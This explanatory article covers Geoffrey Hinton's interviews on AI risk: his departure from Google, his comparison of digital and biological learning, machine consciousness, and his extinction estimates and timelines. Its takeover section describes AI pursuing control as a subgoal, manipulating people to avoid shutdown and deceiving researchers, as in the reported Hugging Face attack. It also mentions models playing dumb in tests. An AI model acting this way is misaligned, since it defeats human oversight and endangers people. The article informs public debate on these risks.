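# Geoffrey Hinton's interviews on AI risk since leaving Google

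## Why Hinton left Google in May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of their connections. In May 2023, aged 75, Hinton announced that he had left Google after ten years there. He has since given many interviews about the dangers of AI, including a segment of the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 and a full episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, in June 2025. Hinton has described his departure, with growing firmness, as a retirement that he timed so that he could speak out, though press reports have usually said that he resigned in order to do so.

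Hinton began work on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when almost nobody in the field thought they had a future. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that the simplest networks, with one layer of adjustable connections, could not even compute whether two inputs were the same. Most researchers concluded that neural networks in general would not work, and preferred to program reasoning directly as rules for handling symbols. Hinton's supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just switched to that approach. The networks took about 50 years to work, and in a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalled promising Longuet-Higgins that he would switch too if they did not work in six months, then asking for another six.

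In 2012, two of Hinton's students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him to build AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. They entered it in the ImageNet Challenge, in which programs train on millions of sorted images and then classify images they have not seen, according to WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. AlexNet did far better than the existing technology. The three formed a small company, DNNresearch, and sold it at auction to Google in 2013 for $44 million. Hinton told Bartlett that he had wanted the money to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and that he had first tried to earn it by teaching an online course.

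Hinton worked half-time at Google, where his work included distillation, a way to transfer what a large neural network has learned to a smaller one. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024, a year and a half after leaving Google, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### How a neural network learns

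Each unit in a network adds up the signals it gets from other units, counting those from stronger connections more, and switches on more or less strongly depending on the total. The numbers that store the connection strengths are called weights, and they hold everything the network has learned. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Hinton gave Bartlett a small example of learning, in which a unit that had been giving another unit 2.4 "votes" for switching on now gives it 2.5.

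The hard part is knowing which weights to raise and which to lower. The usual method is backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made popular in a 1986 paper. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error. It shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and takes the next example. After enough examples the network is good at the task, though nobody has written down how it does it. People design the learning procedure, and the procedure sets the weights using the data. On *60 Minutes*, Hinton compared writing the procedure to "designing the principle of evolution" (transcript in CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*,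 2023).

A large language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict the next word of a text. Given the words "fish and", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow, perhaps 0.9 to "chips" and 0.001 to "cucumber". The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, which is about 0.1 if that word is "chips" and 6.9 if it is "cucumber". A surprising word therefore changes the network's weights a lot, while an expected one hardly changes them. Hinton used the same pair of words with Bartlett to describe, roughly, how a listener's brain may learn from a sentence. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in how to answer people.

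### From the CBS interview to the resignation

In 2021, two years before he left Google, Hinton told graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that autonomous weapons were much more immediate and more terrifying than robots taking over, "which I think is a very long way off". CNN quoted the address when he resigned. He changed his mind around the time ChatGPT came out, when he concluded that digital networks share what they learn far better than brains can.

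The first widely quoted sign of the change was an interview with Brook Silva-Braga of CBS, published on 25 March 2023, while Hinton still worked for Google. News articles took two words from it, "not inconceivable", as his view of whether AI would wipe out humanity. Silva-Braga had asked what the chances were and whether one could put a number on them, adding that Hinton could laugh the question off or leave it unanswered. Hinton laughed and declined to give an estimate, putting the chance somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then saying that it was not inconceivable and "That's all I'll say." The conversation was at least as much about bad rulers as about runaway machines. Just before this exchange, Hinton had been talking about Vladimir Putin, who he thought would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them. After it, he said that sensible people would try to develop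 AI so that it did not wipe out humanity, but that he worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible. He had also already begun to shorten his timelines in the same interview.

Sources differ on whether Hinton gave notice in March or April 2023. VentureBeat, citing the *New York Times* article of 1 May, put it in the previous month, which would be April. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* drew on the same article but put it in March. April fits the newspaper's wording better. Hinton spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on Thursday 27 April, and had left by the end of the month.

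Cade Metz broke the news in the *New York Times* on 1 May, writing that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. Hinton objected to the second point in a Twitter post the same day, which Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced. He complained that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

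Metz's article had also included praise from Hinton, who said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. But he said Google was racing to release the same kind of technology now that Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The tweet omits this qualification. Many Google employees had also complained of ethical lapses in the company's AI work, according to a Bloomberg report from the month before that Popular Science cited.

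A third account dates from the same day and has had much less attention. Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* arrived at Hinton's London home ten minutes after the *Times* published. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton called his reasons "complicated" and gave his age first. He was 75 and found technical work harder and harder because it meant remembering many fine details. He also wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. And he wanted to be free of the self-censorship that he thought inevitable in anyone who works for an organisation, even one that gives no orders about what to say.

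Hinton immediately used his freedom to speak about AI's risks. On 3 May he spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference hosted by *MIT Technology Review*, where, according to MIT Sloan, he said he was "sounding the alarm". He told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", a phrase that Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeated. The phrase was unfortunate because a whistleblower normally exposes an employer's secrets, while Hinton had none to expose and was warning about the technology regardless of who built it.

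### The account in *The Diary of a CEO*

Two years later, when Bartlett asked why he had left, Hinton said the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, which he had since "done a very bad job" of doing. He was making more mistakes when he programmed, and this annoyed him. His wish to talk freely about AI safety at the *MIT Technology Review* conference affected only the exact timing.

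Bartlett asked whether Hinton could have spoken freely while still at Google. Hinton said he could have. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked on the subject. But his own sense of obligation as an employee held him back. "You don't feel right saying things that will damage the big company," he said. He was not cross with Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly in holding back its chatbots, though perhaps because it had a reputation to lose. OpenAI had no such reputation, he said, so it could take the risk of releasing one.

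In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Hinton says that Google offered him the freedom to do as he liked and that he held back because of his own scruples. Nothing in it supports the episode's publicity, which described him as having been "silenced". He also says there is still a chance of developing AI that will not want to take over, although the episode's title attributes to him the claim that "We've Already Lost Control".

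Hinton also gave retirement as his main reason in his other late statements. He told the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people, above all about the threat to human existence, which many critics were dismissing as science fiction. *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025) reports that he told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that after 55 years of hard work it was time to stop, and that there was a lot on Netflix he had not watched. He thought that since he was leaving anyway, he could talk about the risks. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said he had always planned to retire at 75 but timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May. He had told Bartlett that he chose the date because of the conference, but the two events were two days apart,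 so both explanations could be true.

In all these accounts, Hinton had no quarrel with Google, wanted to talk about the dangers of AI, and felt he could not do so properly while the company paid him. The accounts differ on which reason came first. In his tweet of 1 May 2023, he gave speaking as the purpose of leaving: "I left so that I could talk about the dangers of AI". By 2025 he was denying that. The *Spectator* interview suggests he did not revise the story afterwards, because he was already putting his age first on the day the news broke. Most likely, he left because of his age, and his wish to speak determined when he left and how publicly. This affects how much weight to give his warning, because retiring on schedule shows less conviction than resigning in protest, though a retiree also has less to gain from speaking. Hinton told Bartlett that being old and unemployed gave him an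 advantage over people still in the industry.

### Whether Hinton regrets the work

Metz wrote, paraphrasing Hinton, that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Quoted directly, Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Metz added that Hinton used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that people go ahead with what is "technically sweet", but that he no longer did so. Headlines then left out "a part of". Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, wrote that Hinton regretted his life's work.

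He told Lazarus on the day Metz's article appeared, "I don't really have regrets," and offered the same excuse. He argued that the decision to work on AI may have turned out to be unfortunate but was wise at the time, because until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain. On *60 Minutes*, the correspondent Scott Pelley also said that Hinton had no regrets, given AI's potential for good, but Hinton does not say so on screen.

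Hinton was gloomier with Bartlett. He said the danger "sort of takes the edge off" his life's work, and that it made him sad that AI would not be only a force for good. He did not feel particularly guilty about what he had developed 40 years earlier, when the programs could do very little and there seemed to be plenty of time to worry, but he felt a duty to talk about the risks now. Asked during Nobel Week in December 2024 what he would change about his career, he said he would like to have been concerned about the existential threat sooner (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Nobel Prize website).

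These answers are more consistent than they appear in headlines. Hinton defends his decision to do the research, given what he knew then, but dislikes where it has led. His own words give little support to the claim that he "regrets his life's work", less than they give to the milder versions in circulation.

### The main interviews

- 25 March 2023: CBS, with Brook Silva-Braga, about 40 minutes.
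- 1 May 2023: *The New York Times*, with Cade Metz, in print.
- 1 May 2023: *The Spectator*, with Ben Lazarus, in print (issue of 6 May).
- 8 October 2023: *60 Minutes*, with Scott Pelley, 13 minutes.
- 14 June 2024: University of Edinburgh, with Vassilis Galanos, a recorded interview on the history of AI.
- 8 October 2024: the Nobel Prize website, with Adam Smith, a short telephone call on the day of the award.
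- 16 June 2025: *The Diary of a CEO*, with Steven Bartlett, about 90 minutes.
- November 2025: Georgetown University, a public discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders.
- 30 December 2025 (date of publication): TMTPost, with Jany Hejuan Zhao, in print.

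## The comparison of digital and biological intelligence

Near the end of his time at Google, Hinton studied whether large language models could use less electricity by running on analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages instead of 0s and 1s. The work changed his mind about AI. He told Bartlett, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that it made him realise how much better digital machines are at sharing information. He based most of his later warnings on this comparison.

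### Mortal computation

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. This takes precisely made chips and a lot of energy. Hinton (2023) suggested in the lecture summary *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that learning machines could do without this separation and compute using as little energy as brains do.

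An analog chip can do a neural network's arithmetic with very little energy. A voltage represents how active a unit is, and a component's conductance represents a weight. The current through the component is the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up. A digital chip needs many switching operations for each multiplication and has to fetch the weight from memory first. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, attribute part of the energy saving to computing inside the memory itself.

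The drawback is that no two analog chips are quite alike. A network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's peculiarities, so its weights are useless on another. When the chip fails, that knowledge is lost, which is why Hinton calls the idea mortal computation. He described it in December 2022, along with a learning method for such chips called the Forward-Forward algorithm. Backpropagation needs an exact model of what every unit computed in the forward pass, which nobody has for an analog chip. The new method instead runs real and false data forward through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network responds strongly to the real data and weakly to the false.

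In an interview that month with Radical Ventures, an investment firm whose backers include Hinton, he imagined a toaster with the abilities of the language model GPT-3. It would cost a few dollars, run on a few watts and be "remarkably stupid" at first, because each toaster would have to learn for itself. At that stage he presented mortality as a drawback worth accepting for low power use.

He soon reversed the comparison. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him as saying in 2026 that he had always expected AI to get smarter by becoming more like the brain, until he saw that digital systems had something "much better than our brains". He described the change to Bartlett as "a eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT. The closest to a single turning point was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, which Hinton had long regarded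 as the sign that a machine really understood. By his own account, it took two discoveries to change his mind. PaLM convinced him that the networks understood, and the analog work convinced him that they could learn far more than people. The headline of Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* credits only PaLM.

Weight sharing did not alarm Hinton at first. In January 2023, while still at Google, he explained it to Brooke Gladstone in WNYC's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, and agreed that it was as if computers were telepathic. When she asked which uses of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. He declined to guess how AI might change life more than five years ahead. By May, although the engineering had hardly changed, he had drawn a different conclusion from it and was warning that machines might take over.

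### How copies of a network share what they learn

A digital network consists of its weights and the instructions for using them, so engineers can put exactly the same network on thousands of machines. Each machine works through different data, and backpropagation gives it a small proposed change for every weight. The machines average these proposals and all apply the result. Suppose that a weight stands at 2.4 in two copies, and that one copy's data call for 2.5 while the other's call for no change. Both copies move to 2.45. With N copies, the rule for each weight is:

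new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N) / N

The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from data that only the others saw. The result is the same as training one network on all the data in a single large batch, but it takes a fraction of the time. Hinton called this "very democratic" on the Big Technology Podcast in June 2026, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. If a fire destroys every machine, a saved file of the weights is enough to recreate the network on new ones. Hinton told Bartlett that this solves the problem of immortality, though only for digital things.

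All of this is established engineering, and companies train large language models in roughly this way. Hinton's shorter explanations leave out some limits. The copies must start out identical and stay synchronized. If two networks learned separately from different starting points, the same weight would have a different function in each, and averaging their weights would normally ruin both. Sharing also happens mainly during training. Companies usually freeze a chatbot's weights before releasing it, so the copies in public use do not continuously share information from their conversations.

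Brains cannot share in this way because every brain has its own wiring. Hinton told Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker*, in WNYC's *Geoffrey Hinton*, that knowing the connection strengths in Rothman's brain would be of no use to him. He dismissed uploading a mind to a computer for the same reason. In the interview with Radical Ventures, he said that uploading would also require every transmission delay, the exact behaviour of every neuron and the chemicals in its local blood supply. People have to teach each other with words and examples instead, and the pupil's brain must learn to produce similar answers in its own way.

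### What the numbers show

Hinton gave Bartlett figures for how much faster digital copies share information than people do. A sentence holds perhaps 100 bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and people pass on about 10 bits a second. Copies of a large network exchange around a trillion weights. Counting only one bit per weight, a single exchange carries 10¹² bits, as much as ten billion sentences. Someone talking at 10 bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to say that much. If the copies make one exchange every second, they share information 100 billion times faster than people, which is more than the "billions of times better" that Hinton claimed.

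But these figures measure the size of the message, which is a poor guide to how much the other copies learn from it. Each copy calculates its weight changes from the data it has just seen, so the changes cannot contain more information about the world than those data did. If a copy reads a million words between exchanges, at 20 words and 100 bits to a sentence, it takes in five million bits. The trillion numbers it sends out therefore contain at most five million bits of information about the world, 200,000 times less than the count of weights suggests. Averaging loses some of that information because the changes from different copies partly cancel out.

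The advantage comes mainly from the number of copies reading. If ten thousand copies read a million words each, they cover ten billion words between them, and every copy benefits from all of it. One person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need 76 years to read the same text. The advantage is therefore a factor of thousands, and Hinton uses this smaller figure in his 2023 summary, where he says that chatbots can "learn thousands of times more than any one person". His argument would have been just as strong if he had kept to that figure in interviews.

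On *60 Minutes*, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do", according to the CBS News transcript. He took this to suggest that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". If GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, knew thousands of times more than a person, as he told Bartlett, it would have stored at least 100,000 times as much per connection.

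This argument is an inference, and it is weaker than the argument from copying. A connection in a brain is a living structure whose behaviour changes from moment to moment, so it is not obviously equivalent to one number. Brains also use many of their connections to see, move and keep the body going, which a quiz does not measure. The chatbot has learned from more words, too. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 150 million by the age of 20, while large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many.

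People are therefore much better at learning from little data. An 80-year-old has lived for about 2.5 billion seconds and has some 40,000 neural connections for each second. Evolution had to make brains good at learning a lot from little experience, using plentiful connections. Training a language model is the opposite problem, because it requires fitting an enormous amount of text into relatively few connections. Backpropagation may be the better method for that problem without being better in general.

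Brains also use far less energy than AI systems. Gladstone put the brain's power at about 30 watts, whereas one high-end AI chip draws hundreds, and training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks. Hinton has never disputed this, but he claims that when energy is plentiful, the ability to copy and share knowledge matters more.

Hinton has been less sure whether AI trained on text written by people can become much smarter than they are. In 2025 he told Bartlett that training on human data might somehow impose a limit. By June 2026, however, he thought models could get much smarter without much more data, by reasoning about the inconsistencies in what they already believe, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*.

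### Whether language models understand

Fast learning is much less worrying if the networks learn only which words tend to go together. In his Nobel Week interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton complained that some scientists still call language models "just a statistical trick". Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, by a fellow speaker at a Toronto conference in October 2025, takes a view similar to those scientists', that the models place probable words and do not think.

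Hinton agrees that the models predict the next word, but argues that nobody can do this really accurately without understanding the sentences. He told Rothman that people also predict the next word. A word comes to a writer halfway through a sentence, and the writer cannot say why, but has drawn on "more or less everything you ever learned" to find it. The weak point in the argument is the word "accurately", because a predictor can get many words right using memorised phrases and crude associations. Good average performance therefore does not prove understanding, and problems that are new to the model are a better test.

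Hinton attempted such a test on *60 Minutes* by typing a riddle into GPT-4. He told it that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow and that yellow paint fades to white within a year, then asked what he should do if he wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. It added that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and that the colours might not match once the yellow had faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The answer required combining a fact about paint with a deadline, which word association alone is unlikely to explain, although this was only one riddle, posed once on television.

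Hinton also told Bartlett that he had asked GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy: a hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton thinks the model found the analogy during training because it had to fit so much into a trillion connections. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how each case differs, takes less space than storing every case in full. From this he concludes that AI will be more creative than people, since it will find analogies that nobody has seen.

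Hinton's point about compression is sound, but the compost example cannot confirm it, because the model's training data may well have included someone comparing compost to a bomb, even if the model had no web access. His sock example from January 2023 is harder to explain as copying. When ChatGPT described a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it wrote that socks are endowed with inalienable rights "by their manufacturer". It had inferred that a manufacturer is to a sock what the Creator is to people.

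More systematic evidence has the same difficulty. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, cites the psychologist Michal Kosinski's tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes or feels. GPT-3 answered 40% of the classic questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%, although nobody had designed either model to have this ability. However, classic questions are the most likely to appear in the training text, along with their answers. Wright then made up a new case, asking ChatGPT what a pupil would feel on seeing a teacher humiliate a classmate whose girlfriend the pupil was attracted to. ChatGPT answered Schadenfreude and explained why.

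When Hinton began giving these interviews, critics could fairly point to chatbots' weakness at explicit reasoning. He told Gladstone that the big chatbots "aren't so good" at it, and that people are not either. That objection is much weaker now that models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, an ability that, as Wright notes, emerged from training before engineers set out to improve it. Critics can still deny that the systems understand as a person does, but it is much harder to claim that they only repeat what they have read. The argument about danger requires only that they can do more than repeat, not that they understand as people do.

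### Subjective experience

Hinton also believes that chatbots that handle images as well as text already have subjective experiences. He asked Bartlett to imagine one with a camera and a robot arm. It points correctly at an object in front of it until somebody puts a prism over the lens, and then it points to one side. When told about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is really straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of the object being elsewhere. Hinton thinks people use the phrase the same way. In his view, a drunk who reports little pink elephants is describing what the world would have to contain for his perception to be accurate, rather than elephants in an inner theatre. The example shows that a machine could use the words correctly, but it shows that the machine feels something only if Hinton's theory of what the words mean is right, which his opponents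 reject.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the best-developed objection in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that intelligence is about doing things and consciousness is about what it is like to be something, so progress in one need not bring the other. He also answers a thought experiment that Hinton put to Bartlett, in which somebody replaces a person's brain cells one by one with devices that behave identically. Hinton argues that consciousness would not stop at any step. Seth replies that no such device is possible. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism.

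Hinton had made much of this reply himself in 2022, when he said that nobody could separate a brain's hardware from its software. Seth borrows the idea of mortal computation to make the case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Hinton could answer that his experiment concerns what is possible in principle. According to Ball's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, has pointed to a gap in Seth's position, which is that nobody knows which of the countless differences between neurons and silicon matter.

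Hinton has become more willing to say that AI systems are conscious. On *60 Minutes* he said they probably weren't, because they had little self-awareness. He told Bartlett in 2025 that he was ambivalent. In June 2026 he said "I believe they're already conscious", according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. As evidence, he said that models sometimes play dumb in tests or ask whether somebody is testing them. He added that researchers then describe the model as "aware" of the test, which he argued means conscious in ordinary speech.

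This is his weakest argument, because it rests on the researchers' choice of word. Big Technology reports that critics argue a model can detect a test without feeling anything, and Ball calls the reasoning "the flimsiest". Other experts who take machine consciousness seriously have been more cautious than Hinton. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade.

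## Hinton's estimates of extinction risk and of when superintelligence will arrive

Hinton's main fear is that AI systems much more capable than people could take lasting control of human affairs against people's wishes. He thinks a capable system with an ordinary goal would be enough for this to happen, even if it were not conscious and nobody had built it to be hostile.

### How a takeover could happen

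An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps without supervision. It has to break its goal into smaller aims, or subgoals. For example, to book a holiday, it must first find out which flights have seats. Most subgoals belong to one task, but a few help with nearly any task. An agent that has been switched off cannot finish its work, so staying in operation is useful whatever the goal, as is having more money, more computers and more influence over what people do. An agent could pursue these subgoals without fearing death or enjoying power. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's warning that AI will aim to "get more control". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same argument in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*. Hinton admitted to Bartlett that he had been slow to see a risk that others recognised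 20 years ago.

In an interview with *The Atlantic* in September 2026, Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, as Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and probably did not intend to die for it. Hinton therefore expects a superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost all mental tasks) to understand its instructions. He worries about what it would care about, because it could understand what people meant and still pursue something else. He said of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, simply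 to get things done.

Control could pass from people to AI without violence. Hinton asked Bartlett to picture a dim chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, with a brilliant assistant who makes all his ideas work. He feels in charge, and the arrangement goes well until the assistant wonders why the company needs him.

Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that an AI would talk people out of switching it off, the usual proposal for stopping one. It would not need a robot body to do this. "They will be able to manipulate people," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2024), because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

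Hinton is vaguer about how a takeover would end in extinction. He told Bartlett that a superintelligence would probably use something biological, such as a virus that was very contagious, very lethal and slow-acting enough to infect everybody before anyone noticed. When Bartlett suggested a false warning of a nuclear attack, Hinton replied that there were too many possible ways for speculation to be worthwhile. He also said that AI would need people for a while to run the power stations, which suggests that AI would gain control well before it could do without people.

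Hinton cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as evidence that agents already form such subgoals. OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack and hid what they had done from researchers. The attack supports his argument about deception, but it is weaker evidence that a system could keep control once people tried to take it back. The International AI Safety Report, published early in 2026, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

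The argument also has a gap. Control may be useful for almost any goal, but a trained system will not necessarily seek it, since developers can train against that tendency. It is unclear whether such training removes the tendency or teaches the system to hide it.

### How likely Hinton thinks it is

Hinton's best-known risk estimate is 10 to 20%. The figure has stayed much the same since 2024, but the event and period it refers to have changed between interviews.

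- March 2023, CBS: it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He gave no number and no period.
- May 2024, BBC *Newsnight*: a probability of one half that, in five to 20 years, people would have to confront an AI trying to take over. This includes attempts that fail.
- June 2024, a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models: more than 50% for the existential threat, with no period.
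- 27 December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme: 10 to 20% for human extinction. *The Guardian*'s report gave the period as three decades.
- April 2025, CBS: 10 to 20% for a takeover, with no period. He called it a "wild guess", as Fortune reported.
- June 2025, *The Diary of a CEO*: 10 to 20% that AI will "wipe us out", with no period. He called this "just gut".
- 9 September 2026, *Newsnight*: 10% for AI killing everybody, in reply to a claim about the next ten years.
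- 13 October 2026, *The Guardian*: no new number. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives his standing estimate as 10 to 20% for humanity's extinction in the coming decades.

At the METR session, Hinton said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he usually gave 10 to 20% to allow for the opinions of people he knew who thought the risk was lower. That would make the public figure a rough average of expert opinion rather than his own estimate. But he told Bartlett that the figure was a gut feeling, based on the fact that people are still the ones making these systems and are "pretty ingenious".

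The *Newsnight* exchange followed a public row at Anthropic, a leading AI company, where the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He added that nobody knew how to work out such a number, but it would be silly to say 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

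This figure implies a higher yearly risk than the one he gave in 2024, because it covers a shorter period. If the risk P over T years is spread evenly, the risk in each year is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). A 10% risk is about 0.35% a year over 30 years and about 1.05% a year over ten, three times as much. Hinton may have meant to endorse only the number and not the ten-year period, so this is at most a hint that he has become more worried.

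Sometimes the figure also depends on a condition. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, applies the 10 to 20% to the period after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence had an even chance of arriving within ten years, the risk over those ten years would be at most half as large, or 5 to 10%. Hinton has also discussed the risk of catastrophic harm, which could fall far short of extinction. He spoke of a 20% chance of such harm within 20 years in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

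### When Hinton expects superintelligence

Hinton had long thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he told Metz in May 2023 that he no longer believed this. In the CBS interview that March, he had given his old estimate as 20 to 50 years and his new one as 20 years or less, and would not completely rule out five. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted five to 20 years, "without much confidence".

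Some of his later answers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and others are about superintelligence. He called five to 20 years "a reasonable bet" for AGI, as CNN Business reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). In mid-2026, when he was 78, he said on stage that he expected AI to pass human intelligence in his lifetime, according to Fortune (2026).

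| Date | Interview or post | What would arrive | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Twitter | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | CBS | AGI | 10 years or less | By 2035 |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | Superintelligence | 10 to 20 years, possibly 50 | 2035 to 2045, possibly 2075 |
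| August 2025 | CNN Business | AGI | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| Mid-2026 | On stage with Joel Hellermark | AI smarter than people | Within his lifetime | None given |
| September 2026 | *Newsnight* | An AI disaster | Perhaps 10 years or less | By 2036 |

Hinton made his biggest change in the spring of 2023, when he cut decades from his estimate. Over the next two years, his predicted dates hardly moved closer. He gave a range of "five to 20 years" in both May 2023 and August 2025, so the second range ends two years later than the first. His three answers from 2025, all given within four months, differ a good deal, partly because they concern different events and partly because he was guessing.

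By September 2026 he had shortened the estimate again, though he was then speaking of when a disaster might happen. Two other figures from that autumn describe how long people have to prepare, not when superintelligence will arrive. Hinton told *The Guardian* that people "only have a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings they were creating. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety measures, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). His warning that Congress may have only a year to act is also about time to prepare.

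### LeCun and Yudkowsky

Hinton told Bartlett that his own position lies between those of two people he considers extreme. He cited Yann LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, as an example of those who put the risk below 1%. His example of those who are sure that superintelligence will kill everyone was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it since the early 2000s.

LeCun argues that people build these systems and can build them to obey. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, he called it a fallacy that an intelligent system must want control, since the cleverest people are seldom the ones who want to dominate others. He favours "objective-driven AI", which would be designed to pursue only the objectives people set, within fixed guardrails. Hinton's subgoal argument is a reply to the claim about wanting control, because an agent could seek control as a means to an end without wanting it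 for its own sake. The guardrails are a better defence of LeCun's position, if they hold against something cleverer than the people who wrote them. But LeCun means his design to replace large language models, which he thinks cannot reach human-level intelligence, so it offers little reassurance about the agents that companies are now building out of language models.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training selects whatever weights score well, so a system can develop goals that its makers never intended, and that a mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, so they want development to stop. Hinton accepts much of this. He told *The Guardian* that "If it takes over, you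 don't get a second chance." But he disagrees with them about whether research could find a way to make AI safe in time. He told Bartlett that the effort might be hopeless, but that it would be crazy to go extinct because nobody could be bothered to try.

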